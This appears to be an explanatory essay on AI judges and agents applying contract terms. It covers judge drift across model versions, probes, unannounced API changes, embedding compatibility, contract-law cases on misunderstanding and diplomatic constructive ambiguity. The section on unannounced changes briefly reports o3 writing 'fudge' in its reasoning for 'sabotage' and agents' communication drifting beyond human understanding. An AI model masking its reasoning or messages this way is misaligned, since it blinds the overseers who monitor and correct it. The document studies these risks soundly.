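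Upgrading a model can make it a stricter or more lenient judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had successive model versions score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five upgrades shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points, and two made the judge more lenient.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that neighboring releases of the MiniMax models differed by at most 0.022 in accuracy when choosing the better of two answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but two judges that are each right in 80% of cases can still disagree on as many as 40% of them.

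### Why a new pass mark may not be enough

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score that version *v* of a judge gives to a case *x* as

*s_v*(*x*) = *g_v*(*w_v* · *z*(*x*) + *b_v*).

For a hotel, *z*(*x*) would hold the judge's assessments of things like location and cleanliness, *w_v* the weight of each, and *b_v* a fixed offset. The function *g_v* turns the total into a score. An upgrade can change any of the last three, and each change needs its own remedy:

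| What changes | Effect on the hotels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Offset *b_v* | All scores shift, and the order stays the same | Adjust the pass mark |
| Weights *w_v* | Some hotels trade places | Judge the cases again, or keep the old judge |
| Scale *g_v* flattens | Nearly all hotels get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang found something close to each of these when they tested three upgrades on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 reordered the proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30% were not in the new judge's top 30%. Some turnover also occurs when the same version rescores the proposals, but the upgrades added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to it.

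The researchers propose that about 200 calls on a small set of fixed cases are enough to find out which kind of change has happened before the new judge scores anything important. Even when the change is a simple shift, adjusting the scores corrects the average much better than it corrects individual verdicts. After the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%.

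### What stays the same inside a model

A model's internal concepts seem to survive updates better than its verdicts do. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to models built from those bases. The internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

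*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that an updated model can keep a concept but use it differently, which could change a verdict. Probes for a text's authorship still worked nearly as well after later training when they were applied to the model's states at the text itself. But from the middle layers onward, that training had reorganized the states after the text, which the model uses to produce its answer. The buyer could probably reuse an old probe to check that the seller's new model still distinguishes goods on the truck from goods in the warehouse. This is more likely to work with a probe based on distances to shared example texts, which *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found more robust to updates.

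### Changes that nobody announces

Many providers offer version-pinned endpoints, network addresses where they promise to serve one fixed model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply from one check to the next. They found more than 35 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, watching one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year.

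Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that uses prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, so that even a tiny change alters how often it gives each. Both tests detect that something changed, but it may have been only the hardware, and neither shows whether any term of the contract changed. They are useful for deciding when to run a proper retest.

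The system prompt can change as well. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

There is less evidence about agents that adapt to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication drifting until humans can't understand it among the possible failures. Schoenegger and colleagues mention a related case within one model, OpenAI's o3, which consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning when it meant "sabotage". How quickly two contracting agents would develop such habits is unknown.

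Certification can miss drift when agents change in the same way, because they continue to agree with each other. If the seller's and the buyer's agents run on the same model, one update could lead both to count goods on the truck as "delivered", and they would still pass recertification if the test only compared their verdicts. To catch this, the parties need some test cases whose answers people fixed at signing. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses the same idea to tell a change in a judge from a change in what it judges. Its fixed cases and their human labels never change, so any change in the scores on them must come from the judge.

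### Freezing the judge

For a short agreement, the simplest choice is to name one model version and one prompt and use them until the end. This suits the travel contract, which lasts 30 days at most. During a longer agreement, the provider may replace or withdraw the model before the contract ends. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

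To keep model updates from changing how their terms are judged, the parties can choose a model with public weights, store a copy, and identify it in the contract by its cryptographic fingerprint. Somebody then has to pay to run that copy for as long as the agreement lasts. The copy also keeps the model's weaknesses, so anyone who finds a way to manipulate it can keep doing so.

### A file of decided cases

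The parties can instead accept a successor model if it reproduces the old judge's verdicts on a file of cases. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in average score at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest shift took about 100. To show with 95% confidence that a successor changes no more than 5% of verdicts, the parties need 59 cases with no changed verdicts, the same number as for certifying a term.

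Requiring the new judge to match every old verdict may be too strict, because some judges give different verdicts when run again on the same case. When Guo reran Gemini 3.8 Flash on about two dozen papers, five switched between accept and reject. The parties can run the old judge several times before signing, put the cases it always decides the same way into the file, and have people settle the others.

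The parties should also keep some of the cases in the file private, since a later model may have seen published ones in training. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognizing, when about five acceptances were expected. Like a certificate, the file covers only the kinds of cases it contains.

### Retesting and renegotiating

When the parties' own agents apply a term, there may be no single judge to freeze. Schoenegger and colleagues propose retesting certified terms on fresh cases at set intervals and dropping those that fail. They simulated this over 50 rounds with the six color terms from their earlier experiment, and changed one agent's use of a term in round 10:

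| What the agents do | Disagreement on certified terms | Certified terms (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.2% | 4.4 |
| Keep the old certificates | 4.6% | 4.4 |
| Retest and drop the failed term | about 2% | 3.5 |
| Retest, then renegotiate | about 2% | 4.0 |

The 4.6% is below the 5% limit that each term had to meet, but it is an average over all certified terms. If the terms came up equally often, the one that changed must have gone from about 2% to about 13%. Parties that monitor only the overall rate could miss this, so they should check each term separately.

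The longer the interval between tests, the more damage drift can do. Suppose the buyer places 200 orders a year and the agents retest monthly. A change just after a test would affect about 17 orders, and at an error rate of 13%, about two of them would go wrong. The agents would catch most changes sooner than on a monthly schedule if they retested whenever a provider announced a new version or a quick check suggested drift.

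Dropping a term keeps the others reliable, but it works poorly for a contract whose payment depends on that term. Renegotiation, in which one agent adopts the other's reading of a term, recovered just over half of the lost vocabulary in the simulation. The researchers describe the mechanism as a sketch.

Their rule that the longer record of verdicts prevails favors the larger business and can also reward the party that caused the problem. Suppose the seller's agent has 5,000 recorded verdicts and the buyer's has 300. An update makes the seller's agent count goods as "delivered" once the carrier has promised a pick-up time. The term fails its retest, and the seller's agent's new reading becomes the standard because its record is longer, even though most of that record follows the old reading. An agent could also lengthen its record simply by judging more cases.

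The ledger allows a fairer rule. Both agents judge the old cases again, and the one whose verdicts have changed has to return to the verdicts it gave when the parties signed. If neither has changed, new kinds of orders have probably exposed an existing difference, and the parties should settle it.

### Stored embeddings

A contract can also refer to an embedding. For example, a clothing company might accept any fabric whose photograph has an embedding with a similarity of at least 0.9 to the stored embedding of an approved sample. When somebody replaces the encoder, new embeddings are no longer comparable with the stored one.

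Search engines and photo collections face this on a large scale. The usual solution is to run every stored item through the new encoder, which engineers call backfilling. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed training the new encoder so that its output works with the old embeddings. An encoder usually learns together with a classifier that has to name the right category from the embedding. Shen and colleagues keep the old classifier frozen and train the new encoder to minimize

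*L*(new classifier, new encoder) + *λ* × *L*(old classifier, new encoder),

where *L* is the classification error and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. The new embeddings must therefore also make sense to the old classifier, which pulls them toward the old layout.

They tested this on pairs of face photographs. The figures show how many matching pairs the system accepted when it let through one false pair in 10,000:

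| First photograph | Second photograph | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | Old encoder | 77.9% |
| New encoder, trained independently | Old encoder | 0.0% |
| New encoder, pulled toward each old embedding | Old encoder | 3.1% |
| New encoder, backward-compatible training | Old encoder | 80.3% |
| New encoder, trained independently | New encoder | 87.0% |

Compatibility gave about a quarter of the improvement that full backfilling would have. It also lowered the new encoder's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.4%, and Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (*Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, 2021) warn that this loss can be significant. They store extra information with each old embedding so that a later program can convert the embedding to the new format. Converting new queries to the old format has worked less well. On one typical upgrade, Zhao,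 Zhang and colleagues (*When the Bill Falls*, 2026) found that the best of five converters retrieved 64% as many relevant passages as the new encoder, while the old encoder alone retrieved 95% as many.

In these tests, an encoder counts as compatible if it does better on average than the old one, so a particular fabric can still go from accepted to rejected. The parties to a single contract can handle this more easily because they have one sample rather than millions. They can store the photograph itself, run it through the new encoder, and use fabrics they have already accepted or rejected to set a new similarity limit.

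### The meaning at signing or the meaning now

All these methods try to preserve the meaning a term had when the parties signed, but sometimes the parties want that meaning to evolve as circumstances change. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, dealt with such a term in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rica wanted to take tourists along the river.

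Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade", and that "commerce" in 1858 covered only goods in any case. Costa Rica argued that it meant "for the purposes of commerce", and that commerce included passengers and even ordinary contact between villages. The Court accepted Costa Rica's translation but found its definition of commerce too broad, since almost any trip would have qualified.

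To decide whether the original or present meaning applied, the judges started from what both states intended when they signed. States can intend a word's meaning to evolve, and as a general rule the Court presumes they did when the word is generic and the treaty lasts for a very long time or without limit. "Comercio" names a whole class of activity and the right was perpetual, so the Court applied the present meaning, and boats carrying paying passengers, including tourists, could use the river. In other cases the Court had kept the original meaning, as it did for "dispute" in a treaty of 1836.

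By this reasoning, "delivered" in the escrow for a single order should keep the meaning it had at signing, while "applicable safety standards" in a ten-year supply agreement should probably follow the standards as they change. The use of "commerce" had changed for everybody by 2009, but a model update changes how one company's software applies a word, and nothing suggests that the other party agreed to that in advance.

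The contract can specify whether each term is fixed or evolving. For a fixed term, it can include the definition, the decided cases and the version of the judge model. For an evolving term, it can name an outside source, such as the current edition of a published standard, and have the judge consult it each time. Freezing the model alone would be wrong for an evolving term, because a 2026 judge without that source would still apply 2026 standards in 2036.

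## What the law does when the parties meant different things

Even well-tested terms will sometimes mean different things to the two parties, who may find out only after the goods have shipped or the money has moved. The checker cannot help then, because every condition it checked was true. Courts have long settled such disputes. The cases here come from English, American and Singaporean law, and other legal systems may reach different results.

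### Two ships called Peerless

The classic case is the Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). A seller in Liverpool agreed to sell 125 bales of Indian cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay for England, one in October and the other in December. The seller's cotton came on the December ship, and the buyers refused it, saying they had meant the October one.

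The seller's lawyer argued that the ship's name hardly mattered. He said "ex Peerless" meant only that the deal was off if the ship sank, and that the buyers' intention did not count unless they had stated it. Chief Baron Pollock, one of the judges, replied that a buyer of goods in warehouse A would then have to accept similar goods from warehouse B. The buyers' lawyer said that the contract had looked clear until the second ship came to light, so the court could hear evidence of what each side had meant. That evidence would show they had never agreed on the same thing. The judges stopped him there and ruled for the buyers, who did not have to take the cotton or pay for it.

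The report of the case gives no reasons for the ruling and does not establish whether the buyers really had the October ship in mind. The seller had argued that their defense was insufficient in law even if their account was true, so the court assumed it was. The buyers never claimed that the sailing date mattered to them, and they had a good reason to want to escape the contract, because cotton prices had fallen sharply by the time the December ship arrived.

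Later writers disagree about what the case stands for. The usual explanation, which the buyers' lawyer gave, is that a contract needs a "meeting of the minds". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that a contract depends on what people say, not on what they privately think. In his view, the parties had said different things because each had used the name for a different ship. The linguist Sanford Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, also treats the name as a special case. Unlike "chicken", which has two senses that a dictionary can list, "Peerless" has none, so the parties were uncertain only about which ship it referred to.

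Judge Richard Posner (1994), in *Colfax Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, calls the case "enigmatic" and explains it differently. Most contract disputes concern something the parties never thought about, so their minds did not meet on it, yet courts enforce those contracts. According to Posner, a court should release both sides from the contract only when it has no sensible basis for preferring one understanding to the other, usually because neither party is more to blame. This account is the most useful for a drafter because it depends on what each side knew or should have known, which agents can record.

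### The rule on who should have known

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Its rules on misunderstanding are in section 20, which Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints, and section 201, which is in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*. Together they amount to this procedure, applied to the moment when the parties made the agreement:

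1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning applies.
2. If the meanings differed, and one party knew what the other meant while the other was unaware of any difference, the unaware party's meaning applies.
3. If only one party had reason to know what the other meant, the other party's meaning applies.
4. Otherwise, neither party is bound by the other's meaning. If the difference is material, there may be no contract.

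Posner reads *Raffles* as a case in which neither side was to blame, so there was no contract. If the seller had had reason to know that the buyers meant the October ship, and the buyers had had no reason to know that the seller meant a different one, the buyers' meaning would have applied and the seller would have been in breach.

In *Oswald v. Allen* (1969), as in *Raffles*, the court found no contract. Judge Moore's opinion describes how Dr. Oswald, a Swiss coin collector, went to see Mrs. Allen's coins at a bank in Newburgh, New York. She kept a "Swiss Coin Collection" and a "Rarity Coin Collection", which also held some Swiss coins. Oswald thought he was buying all her Swiss coins, while Allen thought she was selling only the first collection. They did not share a language, and the court saw no sensible basis for choosing between their readings. According to the trial findings in *Oswald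 v. Allen* (Southern District of New York, 1968), the only letter she signed about the deal mentioned a trip to Newburgh but no sale and no number of coins. Her estimate of the collection's size also fell from 2,400 coins to about 1,500.

Posner cites three more cases in which the parties could walk away. A program could have caught at least two of the mistakes:

| What the parties agreed on | One side's understanding | The other side's understanding | A check that could have helped |
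|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken price of "fifty-six twenty" | $56.20 | $5,620 | Send the price as a number with a currency |
| Two copies of a building contract, which an architect had falsified | $23,000 | $34,000 | Compare cryptographic fingerprints of the copies |
| A house as security for a loan | The house in Sebastopol, which the cover letter named | The house in Petaluma, which the deed named | Compare property identifiers across all documents |

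None of these checks would have helped Oswald. The cotton traders' copies of the contract presumably matched, so a fingerprint would not have helped them, but an identifier for the ship would have.

### What is chicken?

Judge Friendly opened his opinion in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960) with the words "The issue is, what is chicken?" In 1957 a New York company had sold frozen chicken in two sizes to a Swiss importer. The importer expected young birds for broiling and frying, and sued because the larger ones, of 2½ to 3 pounds, were stewing chickens.

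He went through the evidence in much the same order as a drafter might look for a definition:

- *The contract.* The importer argued that birds of the smaller size could only be young, so the larger ones had to be young too. Friendly replied that an order for apples of two sizes can mix kinds of apple, even if only one kind comes in both sizes.
- *The negotiations.* The parties had exchanged cables in German but used the English word "chicken". The importer said this was deliberate, because the German "Huhn" covers both young and old birds. But the seller's officer testified that he had asked the importer's go-between what kind was wanted and heard "any kind of chickens".
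- *The trade.* One witness said that "chicken" meant a broiler, but in his own purchases he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. Others in the trade used "chicken" for every class. The seller was also new to the business, so the importer had to show that the seller knew of the narrow usage or that the usage was too well known to miss.
- *Government rules.* The contract asked for government-inspected Grade A chicken, and the regulations on grading listed "hen or stewing chicken or fowl" as a class of chicken.
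- *The price.* The importer paid 33 cents a pound. Broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the seller had bought the older birds for 30.

Friendly concluded that the seller honestly believed stewing chicken would satisfy the contract, and that this belief matched one ordinary meaning of "chicken." He did not decide what the importer had meant. As the plaintiff, the importer had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrow sense, and it did not.

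Under the Restatement, which appeared two decades later, the result would depend on whether the importer had reason to know from the price that the seller meant older birds, a question Friendly left open. If so, the seller's meaning would apply. If neither side had reason to know what the other meant, there would be no agreement about the larger birds.

"Delivered" in the escrow example resembles "chicken", because the buyer's sense of the word is narrower than the seller's. If the checker has released the 8,000 EUR on Monday, the buyer has to sue to get it back and may have to prove the narrower sense, which would make the case harder to win. If the money is still in escrow, the seller has to make the claim.

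### Signing a term that is obviously unclear

Colfax, an envelope maker, had two presses that printed sheets 78 inches wide. Its agreement with the printers' union required four workers for four-color printing on presses that size. In 1991 the union sent a summary of changes that included the line "4C 60" Press—3 Men". Colfax's president signed, thinking this meant four-color presses of 60 inches *and over*, which would have cut the crew on each of his presses from four to three. The union meant presses of 60 inches *and under*. The trial judge thought the line covered only 60-inch presses.

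Colfax asked the court to declare that it had no contract. Posner refused because, unlike the cotton buyers, Colfax should have noticed that the line could mean something else. It had gambled that an arbitrator would accept its reading and could not back out when that looked unlikely. The court left the meaning of the line to an arbitrator, as the agreement required for disputes about its interpretation.

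This does not fit the Restatement perfectly. Under section 20, there is no agreement if each party has reason to know what the other meant, and the union may well have had reason to foresee Colfax's reading. Posner avoids the problem by separating hidden ambiguity, which can undo a contract, from obvious ambiguity, which calls for interpretation. Without that distinction, a party could sign any unclear clause and keep the option of leaving the contract.

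Agents can easily end up in Colfax's position. Suppose the buyer's agent writes in its private reasoning, "'Delivered' might mean pick-up here, but the price is good," and then accepts. A court that sees this would have reason to treat the buyer as having taken the risk. Even if the log shows no such doubt, the seller's list of status codes in the buyer's inbox would be evidence that the buyer had reason to know the seller's meaning. Similarly, purchase terms that specify "payment after unloading" would be evidence that the seller had reason to know the buyer's meaning. If both had reason to know, the contract could fail while the goods are in transit, or the dispute could go to an arbitrator.

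### Where a court would disagree with the checker

A court does not always apply a clause literally, even when its wording is exact. One of the Restatement's examples is a contract for horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that their trade treats 49.5% as 50%. A delivery at 49.5% therefore fulfills the contract, although a checker that tests *protein* ≥ 50 would reject it.

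In another example, a pipe manufacturer pays a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet for an output of up to 5 million feet a year, and 30 cents per 1,000 feet for an output over 5 million. If the lower rate applied to the whole output, the royalty on 6 million feet would be 6,000 × $0.30 = $1,800, less than the $2,000 due on 4 million. The Restatement calls this reading unreasonable and applies the lower rate only to the excess, so the royalty is $2,500 + $300 = $2,800. A program that translated the royalty clause word for word would charge $1,000 too little.

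Courts also give great weight to how the parties perform after signing, if one side performs repeatedly and the other knows how, has the chance to object and does not. Suppose the escrow pays at pick-up on thirty orders, all of which arrive safely, and the buyer never complains. If goods then disappear from the thirty-first, the seller can point to the thirty payments as evidence that "delivered" meant pick-up. The buyer may answer that its agent never checked when the escrow paid, but the payment records were available to it.

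The Restatement also ranks the evidence of meaning. Express terms carry the most weight, followed by the parties' conduct under the contract, their earlier dealings, and trade usage. Specific terms outweigh general ones. A buyer that wants its own meaning to prevail after thirty payments made without objection should therefore write that meaning into the contract.

### When software makes the contract

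These rules concern what a party knew, but a program may have made the deal without anyone watching. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange left it with almost no orders, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set this price as a fallback for when market data were missing. Quoine reversed the trades. It argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price, and that such a mistake undoes a contract if the other party knew of it.

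The majority considered whether, between writing the program and the trades, the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. They found that he did not, so Quoine lost. One judge disagreed because he thought any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, because its programmer has chosen in advance how it will react. It does not suit a language model well, because neither the engineers who trained the model nor its user chose how it would read "delivered". The engineers know nothing about this buyer or seller, and the user may have typed only "order 500 units, pay on delivery".

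In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user could not have expected it. As in the Restatement, the outcome depends on which side could have noticed the problem.

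The legal scholar Deborah DeMott reaches a similar result by different reasoning. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, DeMott argues that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes loyalty and can be liable for losses. An AI agent is not a person and has no assets to pay with, so DeMott classes it as a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys. She thinks agency law's doctrine of apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent may act for someone, could still help. Mik doubts that it is needed, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway, and customers may not see a company's software as separate from the company. A tribunal in British Columbia likewise treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

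Treating AI agents as legal agents could also complicate cases of misunderstanding, because the law normally assumes that a principal knows what its agent knows. The seller could then count as knowing everything its model had processed, including one line about unloading in a 90-page document. Mik objects that this doctrine was designed for human memory and that facts are hard to extract from a model's weights.

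### Whose understanding counts

When two models negotiate, a court could look at what the people behind them had in mind, what their programmers knew, what the models "understood", or what the words would mean to a reasonable outsider. The people may never have read the clause. The programmers' knowledge is no help, for the reason given above. A court that relied on the models' understanding would have to decide whether they have any, which philosophers dispute.

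The remaining option, probably the most workable, is for a court to hold each user to the ordinary meaning of the words unless that user had reason to know that the other side meant something else. Messages the agent received, warnings in its log and verdicts in a certification ledger would all be evidence of what the user had reason to know. This would extend the Restatement's test, though courts may choose differently.

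The rule also requires knowing who the users are. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that would link each agent to a legal person. Two companies that already trade with each other can more simply name themselves in the contract and accept responsibility for whatever their agents sign.

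### Asking a language model what the words mean

Parties can also give the question to a language model, and some judges have tried it. In an insurance case about an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He reasoned that models can predict how people use words because they learn from so much everyday writing.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 138 insurance scenarios. In one, a man's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS system in his car. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine wordings, which makes 1,242 questions per model. Some wordings only reversed the order of "yes or no", and others asked whether the man was *not* covered. Slight changes in wording could completely change a model's conclusion, and the models' answers matched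 those of 1,338 people moderately well at best. The 15 models, GPT-4 and 14 with public weights, are now old, but slight rewording also made Claude Opus, a newer model, reverse a third of its verdicts on borderline regulatory conditions.

Answers can change even when the wording does not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had a model summarize the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed, and then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win. Each model got every question 20 times, at the setting that makes its answers least random:

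| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates would overstate the inconsistency in ordinary disputes. The researchers left out cases under state law, which governs most American contracts.

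When a model's answer varies between runs, a party can gain by asking repeatedly. If the model favors the seller in 30% of runs, a seller that can ask ten times and choose which answer to keep has a 97% chance of getting a favorable one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Taking the majority answer from 21 runs reduces the seller's chance of winning to about 3%. A majority vote doesn't correct for a question worded in the seller's favor, so the parties also have to agree on the wording.

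In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) report much better results on a different task. They took real signed contracts, hid a negotiated term, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Because they knew the answer, they could grade the predictions, which critics had thought impossible for legal meaning. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practicing lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%, although the models saw only the rest of the contract.

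Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models used the contract's text. Accuracy fell when they withheld the contract, and when they reversed the direction of other terms, the predictions moved the same way. The models did similarly well at predicting terms hidden in more than 100 other contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from knowing how such deals usually look and one third from the specific wording.

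The models were almost perfect on terms that were normal for the trade, but right only about 60% of the time on unusual ones. That is a weakness for settling misunderstandings, because one side often claims to have bargained for something unusual. If a buyer had negotiated payment on inspection, the model might fill in the standard term, payment on arrival. The experiment also used only terms that both parties had signed, so there was always one right answer to recover. In *Raffles* there was no right answer, and a model that confidently picked the December ship would have been imposing a term the parties had not agreed on.

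The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Models seem good at predicting what parties to an ordinary deal would have written, and less dependable when the text supports both sides. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts weigh such predictions as evidence that the other side can contest, and that parties add a "Choice of Model" clause. The clause should name the model version, the exact question, the documents the model may see, the number of runs and the share that must agree for a verdict. If too few runs agree, the case should go to a person.

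### What to write into the agreement

The cases suggest starting with definitions that refer to something outside both parties. A contract should identify a ship by its registration number and sailing date, and it could define "chicken" as the listed classes in a named edition of the grading rules. For the escrow, the parties could define the goods as "delivered" when the buyer's warehouse signs for them. They should also state that this definition takes precedence over trade usage and each side's own status codes, and that an automatic payment does not mean either party accepts a different reading.

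The parties can list agreed examples beside each definition. "Goods on the truck: not delivered" would have settled the escrow question, and from "49.5% protein: acceptable" the checker's programmer can see what the number 50 means in that trade. Courts give specific terms more weight than general ones, so an example will probably prevail if it conflicts with a loosely worded definition. For a formula such as the pipe royalty, calculating a few amounts on either side of the threshold would expose the wrong reading before anyone signs.

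The parties also need a rule for losses from unforeseen misunderstandings. Courts may undo the contract, but by then the goods could be gone and the money spent. The Restatement's logic suggests that the party better able to notice the difference should bear the loss. In the escrow, that is usually the seller, if the checker relies on the seller's records and the seller knows what its status codes mean. A simple version of the rule would make whoever supplies a term or record bear the loss if its meaning turns out to be unclear. Each side would then have a reason to explain its own vocabulary, though a party could still try to get the other to supply the risky terms.

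Someone must be able to overrule the checker. The contract could hold each payment for three days after the conditions are met, let either side object in that time, and require a deposit from whoever objects to discourage empty objections. The appointed model could decide disputes over small amounts, and a human arbitrator could decide the rest. The arbitration clause should be a separate promise because, as Posner noted, courts will send a dispute to arbitration even when one side claims there was never a valid contract.

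The clause should also specify whether the arbitrator may cancel the contract for misunderstanding, since the three judges in *Colfax* disagreed about this. Posner and a colleague thought the arbitrator could still find that the parties had never agreed, while the third judge thought the court had already settled the point. The parties also have to use the clause. The chicken contract provided for arbitration by the New York Produce Exchange, but neither side asked for it, so Friendly treated the clause as abandoned and decided the case himself.

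## Leaving a term ambiguous on purpose

Courts hold a party to an unclear term if it should have noticed the problem before signing. Sometimes both sides notice the problem but choose to leave the term unclear, because any clear wording would make one of them reject the agreement. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate one of the best-known examples.

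### Withdrawal from territories

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)*, which sets out principles for a lasting peace. One principle in the English text is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which means "from *the* occupied territories" because "des" combines "de" and "les".

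Israel reads the English text of Resolution 242 as not requiring it to leave all the territory, while almost all other UN members read the clause as covering all of it, according to an editor's note in Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*. Those members rely partly on the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. Israel can point to another principle in the resolution, the right of every state to "secure and recognized boundaries". My Jewish Learning's *U.N. Security Council Resolution 242* describes the vagueness as intentional, since negotiators had changed "all the territories" to "territories". Translators into other languages then faced a choice that the Council had avoided. The translator of the German text (UN Security Council, 1967) added a footnote giving both the English and the French wording.

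The ambiguity let Israel, Egypt and Jordan all accept the same text. Egypt and Israel built on that text in their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel gave back Sinai. The ambiguity also postponed the question of how much of the other land Israel had to leave, which governments still argue about. The delay affected the two sides unequally, because Israel held the land in the meantime.

### What the United States acknowledged

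In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States and China had to address Taiwan, which Beijing claimed and Washington still recognized as the seat of China's government. The American side "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and adds that it "does not challenge that position". Beijing could treat this as acceptance, but because the wording strictly describes what other people believe, Washington could tell its allies that it had accepted nothing.

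The Chinese text of 1972 used a verb close to "is aware". When the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again used "acknowledges", but the Chinese text used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognizes". American officials told the Senate that they regarded the English text as binding.

The wording allowed two governments that had barely spoken for two decades to cooperate against the Soviet Union and later to trade. It postponed any agreement on Taiwan's status, and the two sides have quarreled over American arms sales to the island ever since. It also harmed people in Taiwan who did not think of the island as part of China, since the sentence about "all Chinese" excluded their view and nobody had consulted them.

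### Weapons within two years

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in Northern Ireland to be shared by unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Unionists wanted the IRA, an armed group, to give up its weapons before its political ally Sinn Féin took office, but Sinn Féin would not accept that condition.

In the Good Friday Agreement, the parties confirm their intention "to use any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums approving it. Sinn Féin could sign this without admitting that it spoke for the IRA, and unionist leaders could point to the two-year limit. The agreement did not make disarmament a condition of holding office, and it set no penalty for missing the deadline.

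The ambiguity secured the deal, and 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved it. But the parties then spent years arguing over the question they had avoided. The new government first met in December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The two-year limit passed in May 2000 before the IRA had given up any weapons. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. Shared government was suspended again in 2002 and did not return until 2007. By then harder-line rivals had overtaken the two moderate parties that had led the negotiations.

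### Whether such agreements last

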